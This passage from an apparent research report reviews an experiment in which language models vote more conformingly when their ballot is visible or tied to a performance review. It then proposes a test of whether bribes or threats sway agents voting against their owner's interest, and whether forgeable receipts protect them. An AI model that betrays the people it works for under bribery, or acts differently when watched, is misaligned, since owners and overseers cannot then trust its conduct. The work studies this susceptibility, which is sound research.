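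### Telling agents that a ballot is secret

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of the secret ballot. Models voted on whether to display an apple or a banana in a meeting room. Each model had a stated preference, and other participants told it they preferred the other fruit. The experiment changed a single sentence in the instructions, which described the ballot either as named and visible to the group or as secret.

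Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the names, but it conformed more when the instructions added that the vote would count in its performance review. So visibility can change how a model votes even without a bribe or threat, and the effect can be stronger when a reward might depend on the vote.

The ballot in this experiment was only weakly secret. The instructions included a promise not to reveal the vote, but didn't specify whether the model could prove to someone how it had voted. The experiment also had no briber or extorter.

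No published experiment appears to have varied only whether an agent can prove its action and measured the effect on bribery or extortion. Cahyono changed what agents could prove, but also changed the quality of the work and offered no bribes. Seyedin and colleagues included bribes but didn't vary what voters could prove.

### The missing experiment

The contract vote could fill this gap. The design below, with its figures and predictions, is original to this report.

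Each of the five agents is supposed to earn points for its owner, who loses 10 if the agent votes for the worse supplier, whichever supplier wins. In each round, a simple program acting for the worse supplier offers one agent a bribe or threatens it with a penalty. The program pays or punishes automatically, so the agent has no reason to doubt the offer or threat. The other four agents follow fixed rules. Nobody announces the result until the program has acted, because the result would be evidence of how the agent voted.

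After voting, the agent gets a receipt and sends it to the program. Only the reliability of the receipt changes, and the agent knows before it votes which kind it will get:

- A reliable receipt always shows the true vote.
- A noisy receipt shows the wrong vote one time in four.
- A forgeable receipt shows whichever vote the agent asks for.

The distinguishing gaps are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the smallest bribes that work should be 10, 20 and none at all. An agent that cares only about its owner's average score should respond as follows, and the same predictions apply to penalties of the same size:

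| Receipt | Bribe of 5 | Bribe of 15 | Bribe of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Refuses | Obeys | Obeys |
| Noisy | Refuses | Refuses | Obeys |
| Forgeable | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The main measure is how often agents vote for the worse supplier, compared with rounds without a bribe or threat. About 93 rounds in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%.

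The researchers should also measure the gap that the agents' behaviour actually produces. A model trained to be honest may refuse to forge its receipt to the supplier, which could undo the protection. If 40% of the agents that voted for the rival sent a truthful receipt, the gap would be 0.4 instead of 0, and a bribe of 25 could work on an agent that expected to behave the same way.

The agents may not follow the table. If they refuse every offer even with reliable receipts, their training protects them and secrecy adds little. If they obey as often with forgeable receipts as with reliable ones, they may have misunderstood the ballot or may tend to do what they are told. Asking each agent in a separate session whether the supplier could tell how it voted would help distinguish these explanations.

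A second stage would replace the program with an AI supplier that chooses its own offers. If secrecy works mainly by discouraging bribes, the supplier should stop offering them once receipts can be forged, even if some agents would have obeyed. This stage could also vary what the organisers publish before the supplier pays. *B-Privacy* (2025) models this mathematically for voters who cannot prove their votes but whose votes the published totals can still reveal.

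The two firms that trade inspections should also get the same three kinds of receipt, to measure the losses secrecy causes. If each firm puts down a deposit of 6, the trade should continue with reliable receipts but fail with noisy ones, which require a deposit of 8. If receipts can be forged, the trade should fail whatever the deposit.
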